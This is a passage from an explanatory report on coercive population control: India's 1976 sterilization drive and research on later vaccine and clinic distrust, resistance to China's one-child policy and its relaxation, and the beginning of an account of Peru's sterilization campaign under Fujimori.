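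Sur examined why mothers had stayed at home. Mothers in heavily affected states were more likely to give reasons such as "not necessary", "not customary" or "no trust in the facility", but no more likely to cite practical obstacles such as cost, distance or a closed clinic. He took this as evidence that the problem lay in demand for care. But the answer about trust also covered poor service, so mothers who gave it may have been describing their local clinic accurately.

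A later version, *Understanding Vaccine Hesitancy* (Sur 2022), found the same pattern in surveys from 1992–93, 1998–99 and 2005–06. This would fit with parents having passed their distrust on to their children, but also with those states having always had lower vaccination rates.

*Understanding Vaccine Hesitancy*, a further revision by Sur, adds a geographic regression discontinuity. It compares children who live close together on opposite sides of a boundary between a heavily affected area and a lightly affected one. Neighbours are likely to share a climate, an economy and a distance from Delhi, so geography is unlikely to explain a sudden drop in vaccination at the boundary. This addresses the main weakness of the instrument. But if the boundary is a state border, it also separates two health departments that have hired, trained and paid their nurses differently for decades, and a gap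 in vaccination could come from what those departments do now.

### Paying for private care

Most Indian households pay private practitioners, many of them without medical qualifications, even where qualified doctors at public hospitals treat patients free. In *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use*, Sur (2021) attributes part of this pattern to the sterilization drive. Again using distance from Delhi as the instrument, he estimates that exposure to the drive lowered the use of public care by 18.6 percentage points, compared with average use of 44.2 per cent. People in heavily affected states also had less confidence in government hospitals and doctors.

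Avoiding public clinics is a different kind of damage from refusing vaccines, because a family that goes to a private practitioner still wants medicine but doesn't want it from the state. The result fits the idea that coercion discredits whoever carried it out. But the same result would appear if public hospitals in northern India were worse, with fewer doctors on duty or longer queues.

Sur used the Congress party's 1977 vote as a more local measure of exposure to the sterilization drive, reasoning that voters punished the party where the drive had been harshest. But that vote reflected much besides sterilization, so it is a poor measure of the drive alone.

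The table lists the main estimates. Pelras and Renk's estimates are for one unit of exposure on their measure, which is close to the average. Sur's estimates for vaccination and deaths are for average exposure on his measure.

| Study | Outcome | Time after the drive | Estimated change | Sample average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pelras and Renk | Any vaccine | Up to 6 years | −14 points | 75% |
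| Pelras and Renk | Triple antigen vaccine | Up to 6 years | −7 points | 20–22% |
| Pelras and Renk | Hospital birth | Up to 6 years | −6 to −10 points | 8% |
| Sur | All recommended vaccines | About 40 years | −8 points | 32% |
| Sur | Use of public health care | About 40 years | −19 points | 44% |
| Sur | Death before age five | About 40 years | +2.7 points | 4.5% |

### Were the northern states already behind?

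The estimate in the last row of the table is probably too large. It implies that without the drive, fewer than 2 per cent of children in a state with average exposure would have died before age five, instead of 4.5 per cent. An 8-point fall in vaccination could not more than double child deaths, even if Sur is right that most of these deaths are from diseases that vaccines prevent. Fewer hospital births and check-ups would add to the deaths, but probably not enough to account for the difference. More likely, distance from Delhi also reflects other differences between north and south India, such as poverty, sanitation and women's education, so the method includes their effects in its estimate of the drive's effect.

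Pelras and Renk made a similar criticism of Sur's papers in 2021. They called the causal claim "tricky" because northern and southern states could have come to use health services differently over four decades for many reasons. Their data show that the two groups of states already differed in the 1982 survey. A third of mothers could read overall, but literacy was about 14 points lower for each additional unit of coercion, and villages in high-coercion states were slightly further from health facilities. They also cite research that traces part of today's variation in Indian health to 19th-century Protestant medical missions.

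Sur addressed this objection by showing that distance from Delhi did not predict excess sterilization in 1975–76, before Sanjay Gandhi took up the subject, or excess tubectomies in 1976–77, when officials were concentrating on men. He used sterilization before 1976 as a proxy for the quality of the health service because family planning was part of that service.

These tests support the idea that distance captures Sanjay Gandhi's influence on vasectomies. They are much weaker evidence that northern clinics were as good as southern ones. The test for 1975–76 compares growth in sterilizations, which can be the same in states with poor health services as in states with good ones. The number of sterilizations did differ, with Sur's own maps showing more in southern states that year. A convincing test would use vaccination rates or hospital births from before 1976, but Sur has no such data. Adjusting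 for the number of doctors and hospitals today does not make up for its absence.

Pelras and Renk's method is much less exposed to this problem, because comparing siblings removes the effect of any lasting disadvantage. However, it cannot account for differences in how quickly states improved. India's immunization programme began in 1978, and a state with better-run clinics could have expanded vaccination faster. The figures on clinics and staff make this less likely but do not rule it out.

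It is also unclear how the memory would have lasted. Nearly all the mothers of small children in 2015–16 had been infants in 1976 or were not yet born. They could have learned distrust from their parents, but they also experienced a health service that went on recruiting women for sterilization, sometimes in dangerous camps. If that experience kept people away from clinics, the harm came from the programme's conduct after 1977 as well as from the drive. Pelras and Renk found that Congress lost votes over coercion in 1977 but, except perhaps in 1989, not afterwards. Distrust of nurses could outlast anger at a party, since people go on meeting the nurses, but it would be surprising if it lasted forty years without weakening.

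Sur's papers have had less scrutiny than Pelras and Renk's. In his grant report to KAKEN, a Japanese database of publicly funded research, he wrote that his three papers on the Emergency were still under peer review at journals.

### The polio drops

India had nearly eliminated polio when an epidemic spread across the north in 2002, with six times as many new cases as the year before. Vaccinators went from house to house with oral vaccine drops, but some families turned them away. Pelras and Renk quote a *New York Times* report from January 2003 about a Mrs Jahan, who had heard in her Muslim neighbourhood that the drops would make her child sterile. Officials and community leaders attributed the refusals to a rumour that the vaccine was part of a government scheme to control the population.

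The Emergency may have made the rumour more believable in India without having created it. In 1976, armed police had come to Muslim neighbourhoods in the same region to find people to sterilize. Now the government was again sending workers to people's doors, offering something free that nobody had asked for. But the newspaper reported that no one knew how the rumour had started, and similar rumours have spread in places that never had such a sterilization drive. In 2003, several states in northern Nigeria suspended polio vaccination after religious leaders claimed that the vaccine caused infertility.

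Pelras and Renk's survey offers a hint that minorities pulled back from health services after the Emergency began. Among children born before it, 23 per cent of those in minority households had received the triple antigen vaccine, compared with 19 per cent of others. When children born later are included, the figures are 21 per cent for minorities and 24 per cent for others. This reversal occurred whether or not a state had used much coercion, so the main estimates do not capture it. Fear caused by news of coercion elsewhere might well explain it, but the new immunization programme may also have reached better-connected families first.

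Vaccinators overcame most refusals by going back repeatedly and by working with people the families already trusted. UNICEF and its partners recruited thousands of local mobilizers, many of them women, to visit reluctant households. Muslim clerics and universities endorsed the drops, and mosques like the one in Muzaffarnagar that had broadcast calls to resist now announced vaccination days. Vaccinators also had to give children in the crowded, unsanitary districts of the north many doses, because the oral vaccine worked less well there.

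India recorded its last case of wild polio in January 2011 and was officially declared free of the disease in 2014. *Unveiling Public Perceptions* (2023) says the whole effort took more than 30 years. Distrust made the work slower and more expensive, but health workers still reached nearly every child in the districts where sterilization had caused the most anger. The rumour that vaccines cause infertility has persisted. Sur notes that it returned during a national vaccination push in 2017 and again with the COVID-19 vaccines, when the health minister publicly denied it.

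### Violence after the drive

Coercion can also do lasting harm without changing what people think of clinics. Aditi Singh and Sarah Vincent's June 2026 paper, *Male sterilization and violence*, uses digitized district crime records and difference-in-differences to test whether violence changed more in the districts where officials used the most force. In an article for the website Ideas for India, they explain that they measured coercion by how much the share of sterilized couples grew between 1975–76 and 1976–77. This growth ranged from nothing in some districts to 29 per cent in others. Crime figures depend on people's willingness to go to the police, who had themselves rounded up men for sterilization, so some of the violence may never have been recorded. Any increase in violence would be one of the drive's harms, but it would not show that Indians had lost faith in vaccines, public doctors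 or family planning.

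## Popular resistance to birth limits in China

Couples in China lived under compulsory birth limits from the early 1970s until 2021. Unlike Indians, who voted out the government behind the sterilization drive at the first chance, they could not remove the government that imposed the limits. Many resisted anyway, by hiding pregnancies, bribing officials or attacking the people who came to enforce the rules. The Communist Party loosened the limits in the countryside in 1984, largely because it feared unrest, but it kept the one-child policy until 2015 and ended it mainly because the population was ageing and births were too few.

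The one-child policy, which began in 1979–80, tightened a system that was already coercive. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) describes a 1970s campaign called "later, longer, fewer", which allowed two children in cities and three in the countryside. Birth planning workers kept records of women's menstrual cycles and harassed those with unauthorized pregnancies until they agreed to abortions. The fertility rate fell from almost 6 children per woman in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade. At least 70 per cent of the decline between 1970 and the 2010s came before the one-child policy.

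Deng Xiaoping, China's leader from the end of 1978, wanted income per person to rise quickly. Song Jian, a rocket scientist, supplied computer projections that seemed to show only a one-child limit would suffice. The government aimed to keep the population below 1.2 billion in 2000, and in September 1980 newspapers printed an open letter asking party members to set an example.

### Enforcement in the villages

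Beijing passed birth quotas down to each village, much as it did grain quotas. In *Policy Case Study*, the political scientist Tyrene White (2019) explains that couples needed an official permit to have a child, and that women had regular gynaecological examinations to detect unplanned pregnancies. After the first or second child, contraception was compulsory. Rural officials preferred IUDs because women could not easily remove them themselves. Couples who broke the rules faced fines, and local officials who missed their quotas could lose their careers.

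City dwellers complied with the birth limit more readily than villagers. Their fertility rate was already about 1.5 in 1978, many expected a state pension, and their employers could watch them closely. Villagers had no pensions, and a daughter usually moved to her husband's village when she married, so a couple without a son had nobody to support them in old age. Many village officials who had to enforce the limit agreed with their neighbours that it was unreasonable.

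Enforcement ranged from nagging to violence. In the worst cases, officials forced women onto trucks and took them for abortions, sterilizations or IUD insertions. White (1990), in *Postrevolutionary Mobilization In China*, found that officials more typically made women attend meeting after meeting without pay, or harassed couples at home. By the definition used for India, these were still penalties, since a farming family lost income every day a woman spent in a meeting.

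### The campaign of 1983

Between 1980 and 1983 the government dismantled the collective farms. Families now worked their own plots, and village officials lost much of their power over people's incomes. The village women who had monitored pregnancies lost their small allowances and had crops of their own to tend. Senior officials feared that birth control was collapsing, and in late 1982 they launched a sterilization campaign aimed at couples under 40 who had two or more children.

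China carried out 20.7 million sterilizations, 14.4 million abortions and 17.8 million IUD insertions in 1983, according to official statistics compiled by Whyte, Wang and Cai. The number of sterilizations was about four times the previous year's and equaled roughly 20 per 1,000 people, compared with about 13 in India in 1976–77. White cites a count of nearly 9 million "birth control operations" by the end of February 1983, 1.6 times the total for all of 1982. That would put the 1982 total at about 5.6 million, far too low for all procedures but about right for sterilizations alone. If the count covers only sterilizations, the campaign carried out a large share of them within a few months.

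As in India, the quotas led officials to sterilize people who did not need it. According to White, many of the women had finished having children long before and were already using another contraceptive method successfully. The campaign also failed to produce a lasting fall in fertility, which fluctuated for most of the 1980s, partly because a new marriage law made it easier for couples to marry young.

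### Flight, collusion and revenge

A pregnant woman could escape the examinations by leaving her village until the baby arrived. This became much easier during the 1980s, when the government let villagers look for work elsewhere. *Birth Planning Between Plan And Market* (White, 1991) reports that by 1990 more than 20 million people were living away from their registered homes, and that the Chinese press called the parents among them an "excess birth guerrilla corps". From 1987 the government told local offices to refuse work permits to migrants without proof that they had obeyed the birth limits, but many migrants never applied for a permit.

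Parents also hid children after birth. Some returned to the village with a baby they said they had adopted. Others sent a child to live with relatives. KION, an American television station, has told the story of Fang, whose parents hid her, their eldest daughter, to avoid punishment for having a second. She came home at ten but remained registered as her uncle's child and was told to say so if anyone asked.

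An unregistered child could not easily go to school, see a doctor or later get a formal job. The 2010 census found about 13 million people without household registration, most of them born outside the plan. The government ordered officials to register them all, whether or not their parents had paid their fines, only when the one-child policy was ending.

Such deceptions usually needed help from village officials. Some took bribes, some were relatives, and some had unauthorized children themselves. White notes that officials would accept a story about an adopted baby as long as they did not have to record a birth in their own area. Reporting false numbers was easier than confronting their neighbours. A national sample survey put population growth in 1987 at 16.16 per thousand, while official reports had put it at 14.39. In a country of more than a billion, the difference amounted to nearly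 2 million people that year.

Financial incentives also encouraged collusion. After 1984 Beijing made local governments pay for more of the program, and family planning offices came to rely on fines for their basic running costs. An office that prevented every unauthorized birth would have had no fines to collect. Village officials had to collect the fines but often had to pass them on to their superiors, so they gained little from strict enforcement. White concluded that the system rewarded mediocre performance.

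Village men who came home to find that a birth control team had performed an abortion on a wife or daughter sometimes beat or killed those responsible. White cites a newspaper report of 381 "incidents of revenge" against officials in twelve towns and townships of one Jiangsu county over eighteen months. The incidents ranged from property damage to physical attacks, and about a third, or some 120, concerned family planning. Township officials could move to another post, but village leaders had to go on living next to the families they had punished.

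### The harm to daughters

Some couples who were allowed only one child made sure it was a boy. Reports that parents were killing newborn girls became common in the early 1980s. The government at first insisted such cases were rare and confined to backward areas. Later in the decade, more parents abandoned their daughters. From the early 1990s, ultrasound machines in county hospitals and most township clinics let couples learn a fetus's sex and abort girls.

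Unlike hiding a pregnancy or bribing an official, these acts helped couples comply with the numerical limit. They were resistance only in that parents refused to accept the family they would otherwise have had under the policy, and girls suffered for it. In most populations, 103 to 106 boys are born for every 100 girls. China's censuses recorded 111 in 1990, 117 in 2000 and nearly 118 in 2010.

Researchers disagree about how much of China's sex-ratio imbalance the one-child policy caused. White notes that sex ratios also rose in other countries where parents preferred sons and gained access to ultrasound. But in China the imbalance was much worse among second and later children than among first children, as one would expect if couples were using their last permitted birth to get a son.

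Some of China's missing girls were alive but uncounted. The 2010 census counted about 4 million more 20-year-olds than the 1990 census had counted infants, and these extra people included about a million more women than men. Parents and village officials had hidden them from the earlier count. The sex ratio of registered births therefore overstates how many girls had died or never been born.

### Document 7 and the second child

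Some complaints about the 1983 campaign reached Beijing by letter. The number of letters peaked that year and had fallen by 75 per cent by 1985, according to an official document that White quotes. In December 1983 the government replaced Qian Xinzhong, the head of the family planning commission, who had insisted on sterilization after a second child. In spring 1984 the party's Central Committee issued new instructions, known as Document 7.

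The document kept strict birth limits but repudiated coercion. The commission's leaders admitted that their demands in 1983 had been too severe, and wrote that where officials had used coercion, "the main responsibility is ours". They told local officials not to destroy what families needed to farm or live on, which implies that some had been doing so. Birth control methods now had to be "acceptable to the peasants".

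Document 7 also let more couples have a second child, raising the quota from under 5 per cent of couples to about 10 per cent. (White's 1990 article gives 5 per cent for the new quota, but her later account quotes the document more closely.) The change was small, but the document promised further exceptions wherever officials reduced the number of third births, a tactic called "opening a small hole to close a large hole".

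Exceptions to the one-child limit expanded quickly in the countryside. The quota for second births reached 20 per cent of one-child households in 1985 and 50 per cent in 1986, when couples whose only child was a girl became eligible. By 1988 fourteen provinces and regions had adopted this rule for rural couples, and in May that year the commission declared it national policy. By mid-1989 most provinces let rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl, and six let them have two children regardless of the first child's sex. Cities kept the one-child limit.

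Resistance was probably the main reason for the change. White attributes it to fear of a breakdown of authority in the countryside and to widespread anger at both the limit and the methods. The leaders also wanted farmers to produce more, and did not want birth control teams disrupting production or spending the money. When the party's top committee defended the daughter rule in 1988, it said the rule made enforcement easier, prevented infanticide, reduced third births and pleased foreigners. Foreign opinion mattered because the United States had by then cut its funding for the UN Population Fund over China's programme.

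The concession allowed most villagers what they most wanted, a second chance at a son, but it also gave official support to the view that a daughter was not enough.

### Renewed pressure in the 1990s

Local officials took the relaxation further than Beijing had intended, and births exceeded the plan. After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, the leadership was less worried about provoking people. The 1990 census then counted more people than expected and showed clear signs that rural officials had been hiding births. The government kept the daughter rule but began another campaign to enforce the remaining limits.

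This time the state put pressure on more powerful officials. Under the "one-veto rule", a local party secretary who missed his birth targets could be denied promotion or lose his post, even if the economy had done well. White describes officials destroying crops and houses and detaining elderly relatives until a family paid its fine or a woman agreed to an abortion or sterilization. According to later accounts, a new party secretary in Guan county, Shandong, responded to a poor ranking by ordering the abortion of every pregnancy, including first pregnancies, for a hundred days in 1991.

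The government also paid people to report their neighbours' unauthorized pregnancies and hired large numbers of part-time enforcers outside the regular civil service. In Chongqing in 2009, an informer could receive 5 per cent of the fine, about a month's salary. These methods were a response to collusion among villagers, who could hide a pregnancy only if nobody reported it.

Fertility fell below the replacement level around 1990 and kept falling. Part of the decline resulted from stricter enforcement, but people were also getting richer, better educated and more urban. Whyte and colleagues think economic development caused most of the fall after 1980.

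By the mid-1990s rural unrest again worried the leadership, and villagers complained that officials were using birth control as an excuse to extract money. A 1995 family planning document banned seven practices, including beating or detaining offenders and their relatives, destroying houses and crops, and punishing neighbours. The government forbade the worst methods, as it had in 1984, but kept the targets that had encouraged them.

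### Linyi, Bobai and Feng Jianmei

Three later cases show what publicity and protest could achieve under these rules. In 2005 Chen Guangcheng, a blind, self-taught legal activist, collected testimony from villagers in Linyi, a large municipality in Shandong. Local officials who were behind on their targets for limiting births had been forcing women with two children to undergo sterilization and pregnant women to have abortions, some very late in pregnancy. The officials detained relatives until the women turned themselves in. Estimates of the number of people affected ran as high as 130,000, but nobody has independently counted them.

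Chen tried to bring a lawsuit and spoke to foreign journalists. In September 2005 the national family planning commission announced that some officials in Linyi had broken the law, and the authorities dismissed or detained several of them. But in August 2006 a court sentenced Chen to four years and three months in prison on charges of damaging property and disrupting traffic. After his release, officials confined him to his house until he escaped to the American embassy in April 2012.

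The case led the central government to admit that forced operations were still happening and were illegal, but it did not end them. In 2010 officials in Puning, in the southern province of Guangdong, detained more than 1,300 relatives of people targeted in a drive to sterilize nearly 10,000.

In May 2007, people in Bobai county, in the southern region of Guangxi, rioted over fines for breaking birth limits. Higher authorities in Guangxi had reprimanded the county for missing its birth targets, and county officials responded by sending teams to collect fines of between 500 and 70,000 yuan, in some cases for children born years earlier. When families could not pay, the teams took their belongings and damaged their homes. Crowds in several towns attacked government offices and burned official cars. State media reported up to 3,000 rioters and 28 arrests. Residents described larger crowds and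 several deaths, which officials denied.

Bobai county sent officials round the villages to calm people, but the government kept the fines for families who broke the birth limit. The riots did make harsh collection riskier for local officials. That August the national commission told local offices to stop painting threatening slogans on walls and to use gentler ones. The riots may have encouraged this, although the commission had its own reasons to want a better image.

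In June 2012, officials in Zhenping county, Shaanxi province, seized Feng Jianmei, who was seven months pregnant with her second child. Her family had failed to pay a fine of 40,000 yuan. Officials made her sign a consent form and held her down while someone injected her with a drug to induce an abortion. Nine days later, her family posted photographs of her lying beside the stillborn baby, which spread across the Chinese internet.

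The government reacted within weeks. Investigators found that Feng was not entitled to a second child but that officials had violated her rights. Two officials lost their jobs, others received lesser punishments, and the family accepted about 70,000 yuan. In July a group of Chinese scholars published an open letter calling for a change in the birth control law. Unlike the villagers of 1983, Feng's family could show the whole country what had happened, and the debate that followed extended to the one-child limit itself. Reformers had been making their main argument for years, and the case gave them a powerful example.

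### Why the policy ended in 2015

The 2000 census implied a fertility rate of only 1.22. According to Thornton's May 2026 article *Why Xi's Pro-Natalist Turn is Failing*, central officials dismissed this figure because they assumed that parents and officials were hiding births. Leading demographers appealed to the government in 2004 and again in 2009 to relax or end the one-child policy, warning of rapid ageing and a shortage of women.

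Evasion may have prolonged the policy. After thirty years of false reporting, leaders distrusted low birth figures, and many feared a baby boom if they lifted the limit. The government changed course only after the 2010 census confirmed that fertility was very low and a new leadership under Xi Jinping took over in 2012–13.

In 2013 the government first allowed couples to have a second child if either parent was an only child. About 11 million couples became eligible, but by September 2015 only 1.7 million had applied. This weak response removed the fear of a baby boom, and in October 2015 the government announced a limit of two children for everyone. The government's stated aim was the "balanced development" of the population.

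Beijing stopped restricting most Chinese families because it wanted more births, and popular resistance was not the main cause. Resistance was strongest in the 1980s and 1990s, but the one-child policy ended later, when few couples wanted many children. The leadership did not renounce coercion in general, and it kept its power to limit births. Couples who exceeded the limit could be fined until 2021, when the government moved to a three-child limit. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body, has reported that Uyghurs and other minorities in the Xinjiang region were subjected to forced abortions and sterilizations in the same period.

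Resistance still contributed indirectly. It had already forced the government to allow the rural exceptions, which covered much of the population. It also made enforcement so expensive and embarrassing that many professionals in the family planning service wanted to replace penalties with education and rewards.

### How backlash works without elections

In India in 1976 and China in 1983, the central government set targets, and local officials who feared for their jobs sterilized people against their will. Both governments retreated within about a year. India's retreat came through an election, after which every major party renounced compulsion, while China's ruling party revised its own instructions and stayed in power.

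Chinese leaders learned about public anger from letters, unrest and failing enforcement, and then eased the rules where resistance was strongest. Villagers could not vote against the limit, but they could often find an official who would ignore violations, and thousands of such arrangements eventually made the written rule unenforceable. Document 7 partly legalized what villages were already doing.

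Such concessions are easy to withdraw. The leadership relaxed enforcement in 1984 because it feared disorder, and tightened it after 1989, when it had shown it was willing to use troops. No rival party stood to gain by campaigning on the issue. The relief was also unequal, because couples with money, relatives in office or a sympathetic village leader could escape penalties that poorer families could not.

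The system also let Beijing blame local officials. After the abuses in Linyi and after Feng Jianmei's abortion, the government punished a few people for breaking the rules and left the birth targets in place. Indira Gandhi's party also tried blaming local officials in 1977, but Indian voters could reject that defence at the polls.

### Trust in officials and neighbours

People seem to have blamed whoever enforced the policy in person. In *Responsibility-Shifting through Delegation*, the economists Liu and Han (2023) used a 2016 national survey in which people rated their trust in local officials and in neighbours from 0 to 10. They compared urban parents in provinces with strict and lenient enforcement. Parents in strict provinces might differ in other ways, so Liu and Han also compared parents whose first child was a girl with those whose first child was a boy. Parents of a girl were more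 likely to want another child, so strict enforcement should have affected them more. The sex of a first child was close to random in China because few couples used sex selection for first births.

The difference-in-differences reasoning is the same as in the Indian studies. The table gives the change in trust, in standard deviations, among parents of first-born girls relative to parents of first-born boys for a one-standard-deviation increase in strictness.

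| First child born | Main enforcers | Trust in local officials | Trust in neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1979–85 | Officials | −0.42 | No clear effect |
| 1991–2010 | Neighbours and paid informers | No clear effect | −0.29 |

In the later period, strict enforcement also reduced people's general trust in others. Liu and Han conclude that the government protected its own reputation by getting citizens to police one another. They found no sign that people blamed the central government instead, but the survey did not ask about this directly, so they used rough substitutes.

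The later result is more convincing because strictness is measured by the fines each province charged for an extra child, which ranged from about half a year's household income to twelve times that income. Data on fines are largely unavailable for the early 1980s, and eleven of 31 provinces still had no set fines in 1984, so for that period the study measures strictness by the share of couples practising birth control. Liu and Han assume that voluntary birth control was rare then. That is doubtful for cities, where fertility had already dropped to about 1.5 before the policy began. A high share might mean that couples wanted small families rather than that officials had been harsh.

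Some people may also have hidden their distrust of officials from the interviewers. Liu and Han reasonably reply that the older parents did express it in the same survey. A greater limitation is that the study covers only cities. Villagers faced most of the forced operations, and how much trust in the government they lost remains unknown.

Couples who obeyed the birth limits had grievances too. For a doctoral dissertation, Yang interviewed the heads of family planning agencies in three large cities. Yang found that after 2016 they were mainly occupied with the discontent of parents whose only child had died, leaving them with nobody to care for them.

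The death of Peng Peiyun, who ran China's family planning commission from 1988 to 1998, gave people a rare opportunity to criticize the one-child policy in public. State media praised her as "an outstanding leader" after she died on 21 December 2025, but Reuters' *China social media thrashes one-child policy after population control czar dies* (2025) describes a hostile reaction online. One person wrote on the Chinese social media site Weibo that the lost children were "waiting for you over there" (also quoted in the Taipei Times, 2025).

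The reaction was partly unfair to Peng herself. The sociologist Wang Feng, quoted in UC Irvine's *Peng Peiyun, 95, dies; official renounced China's one-child policy* (2025), said that Peng later became as determined to abolish the policy as she had been to enforce it. Still, the posts show that ten years after the policy ended, some people blamed the officials who ran it and were willing to say so on a monitored platform. A few angry posts don't measure public opinion, because people with strong feelings are the most likely to write and censors decide what stays up.

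### The call for more births

The government now wants larger families. Since 2025 it has paid parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. Xinhua's *China distributes childcare subsidies to over 25 million babies in 2026* (2026) reports that 25.16 million children had received the 2026 payment by July, and that the scheme would cost about 110 billion yuan that year. The government has also made the last year of kindergarten free, and Xinhua's *China fosters birth-friendly environment with better services* (2026) reports that roughly 24 million children have benefited.

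Births have fallen anyway, from about 18.5 million in 2016, the first year of the two-child policy, to 15.2 million in 2018. They rose slightly to 9.54 million in 2024, then fell by 17 per cent to 7.92 million in 2025, the lowest since records began in 1949. The population shrank in 2025 for the fourth year running.

Many people have mocked the campaign. Internet users have compared the subsidies to a 50-yuan coupon for a Lamborghini. By one Chinese estimate, raising a child to 17 costs about 538,000 yuan, and three years of the national payment cover 2 per cent of that. Thornton reports that when Xinhua asked its readers online in 2021 whether they were ready for the three-child policy, about 90 per cent chose "not considering it at all" before the agency removed the poll. Online polls are unrepresentative, but a 2023 survey of more than 36,000 college students found that 54 per cent did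 not plan to have children.

The style of the campaign for more births may remind people of the earlier campaign to limit them. In 2016 and 2024 local health departments called on party members to lead the way in having more children, just as the open letter of 1980 had asked them to have only one. Wang Feng, quoted in UC Irvine's *China steps up campaign for single people to date, marry and* (2024), said that officials were using the same "playbook" of administrative power. Jiangxi province has made abortions after 14 weeks harder to get. In February 2026 Weibo suspended the comedian Xiao Pa's account after she joked that if she had a husband and children, she would have to cook for them even with a fever.

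Officials have so far stopped short of forcing people to have children. Around 2005, officials in Yinan, Chen Guangcheng's home county in Linyi, were forcing women to have abortions. In February 2025 a chemical company in the county told unmarried employees to marry within nine months or face dismissal. After public complaints, county labour officials ordered the company to withdraw the notice.

Some research suggests that memories of the birth limits make people less willing to listen to the state. Thornton describes Qian Liu's interviews with 63 women who grew up in rural Fujian in the 1990s and remembered fearing that officials would catch them and take them from their parents. Most thought the policy had no moral legitimacy, and more than two decades later they were still helping one another get round the state's rules. Fang, the girl whose parents hid her, is now 30 and married and does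 not want children, which she attributes partly to the insecurity of her childhood. ASAA's *Counting Births, Carrying Memories* (2026), based on interviews with 44 working women, argues that permission to have more children matters less than whether work and care have changed enough for women to trust the offer.

However, distrust is probably a minor cause of China's low birth rate. Couples came to resent the officials who enforced small families, but they kept having small families after the enforcement stopped. The fertility rate in 2020 was about 1.3, already far below replacement, and Thornton puts more weight on the cost of housing and education and on the habit of investing everything in one child. The policy helped make that habit normal. South Korea never imposed a one-child limit, yet its fertility rate is even lower than China's.

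## Peru's sterilization campaign and the later restriction of contraception

In 1996 President Alberto Fujimori's government began offering free contraception to Peruvian women, who had badly lacked it. Peru never set a legal limit on family size, but the government gave health workers sterilization targets, and many met them by pressuring poor women into sterilization. After Fujimori fell in 2000, politicians who had long opposed modern contraception took charge of the health ministry. They investigated the abuses, but they also restricted services that women were choosing freely.

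### A programme presented as a women's right

Fujimori won the presidency in 1990, dissolved Congress in 1992 and then brought much of the press and the courts under his control. After his re-election in 1995, Congress legalized sterilization as a method of family planning over the objections of the Catholic bishops. That September he defended the change at the United Nations women's conference in Beijing, where he spoke of women's right to decide and criticized the Church for obstructing it. Many Peruvian feminists had wanted such a law for years.

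Poor women in Peru lacked contraception. Rural women had 6.2 children on average, compared with 2.8 for urban women. The National Programme of Reproductive Health and Family Planning, which ran from 1996 to 2000, provided free pills, condoms, IUDs and sterilization in public clinics. In *Family Planning and Child Health Care*, Battaglia and Pallarés compared provinces that the programme reached early with those it reached later, and found that the programme increased the use of both temporary and permanent methods.

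The government also had its own reasons for wanting fewer births. *Las secuelas de las esterilizaciones forzadas en el gobierno de Fujimori* (Ruiz Alvarado, 2019) describes a goal of holding natural population growth to 2 per cent a year, and a racist belief among officials and city dwellers that indigenous women could not control their own fertility.

A letter from the health minister, Marino Costa Bauer, shows how closely Fujimori followed the numbers. *Policy-Making, Trust and the Demand for Public Services* (León-Ciliotta, Zejcirovic and Fernández Bazán, 2022) reproduces the letter, dated 6 August 1997. Costa Bauer reported 64,831 sterilizations in seven months, 43 per cent of the year's goal of 150,000, and blamed a small drop in July on the national holidays. Five months later, his deputy told a newspaper that the ministry had no such goals.

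Public health workers no longer had the right to refuse to perform a contraceptive procedure. The offices with the best results received rewards at annual meetings that Fujimori attended. In the countryside, mobile surgical teams held "health festivals" where women could be sterilized. Peru's recruiters, unlike India's in 1976, were mostly health workers, and over 90 per cent of their patients were women.

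### How health workers got consent

Celia Ramos, a 34-year-old mother of three in the northern region of Piura, went to her local health post in June 1997 for dental treatment. Nurses then visited her home repeatedly to persuade her to have a tubectomy. She signed a form on 1 July and had the operation two days later, at a post without the drugs or equipment to handle an emergency. She had a severe allergic reaction and died on 22 July. In *Caso Ramos Durand y otros vs. Perú* (2026), the official summary of its judgment, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights called the operation a forced sterilization because the nurses had pressured her without explaining the risks or the alternatives.

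That is a wider definition of coercion than the one used here for India, which requires a penalty, physical force or the threat of either. Other Peruvian cases meet the narrower definition. Health workers in the Cajamarca region told Mamérita Mestanza, a mother of seven, that she would be fined and imprisoned for having so many children, though no such law existed. She gave in, and died nine days after the operation in 1998.

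N-IUSSP's *Family planning and child health care* describes repeated harassment of households and offers of food or money. Women also told the ombudsman's office, an independent state body that investigates complaints against the government, that staff had threatened them with the loss of public benefits or had never told them the operation was permanent. León-Ciliotta and colleagues report that in half of the formal complaints, women had not had the required time to think the decision over.

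### Which numbers are solid

Using health ministry records, the ombudsman's office counted 272,028 tubectomies and 22,004 vasectomies performed between 1996 and 2001 on both willing and unwilling patients. The Inter-American Court gives higher totals, probably because it relied on a congressional inquiry that covered all of the 1990s.

Campaigners and journalists often describe nearly all of these women as victims. Jara (2026) writes in *Nueva batalla jurídica para romper impunidad de esterilizaciones forzadas en Perú* that more than 300,000 women were sterilized without consent. Some non-governmental organizations have estimated that only about a tenth of the patients gave properly informed consent. Nurses explained so little that this estimate may be more accurate than it sounds. But a woman who wanted the operation and got a poor explanation suffered a different wrong from one whom officials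 threatened with prison.

Byker and Gutierrez (2021), in *Estimating the Impact of Sterilization under a Government Campaign*, estimated that 70,000 to 90,000 women were sterilized because of the campaign, and that these women had about 0.8 fewer children each as a result. This count does not measure coercion. It would include a woman who gladly accepted a free operation she could not otherwise have afforded, but not one whom a nurse bullied into an operation she would have had anyway.

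| Number | What it counts | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 272,028 women, 22,004 men | Sterilizations in public clinics, 1996–2001 | Official total |
| Over 314,000 women, 24,000 men | The Inter-American Court's total for the programme | Official, but probably includes earlier years |
| 70,000–90,000 women | Women who had the operation because of the campaign | Statistical estimate |
| 6,794 women | People on the justice ministry's register of victims by 2021 | Officials checked the operation; lack of consent rests largely on testimony |
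| 4,172 people | Victims whom prosecutors named in 2026 | Alleged in a criminal investigation, never tested at trial |
| Over 300,000 women | Women often described as forcibly sterilized | Disputed |

The Inter-American Court has ruled in detail on only one woman's case, that of Celia Ramos. But it also found that the state had used coercion and threats to carry out a policy of mass sterilization, organized at the highest levels and aimed mainly at poor, rural and indigenous women. The policy's existence is therefore much better established than the number of its victims.

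### Tamayo, the press and the first opponents

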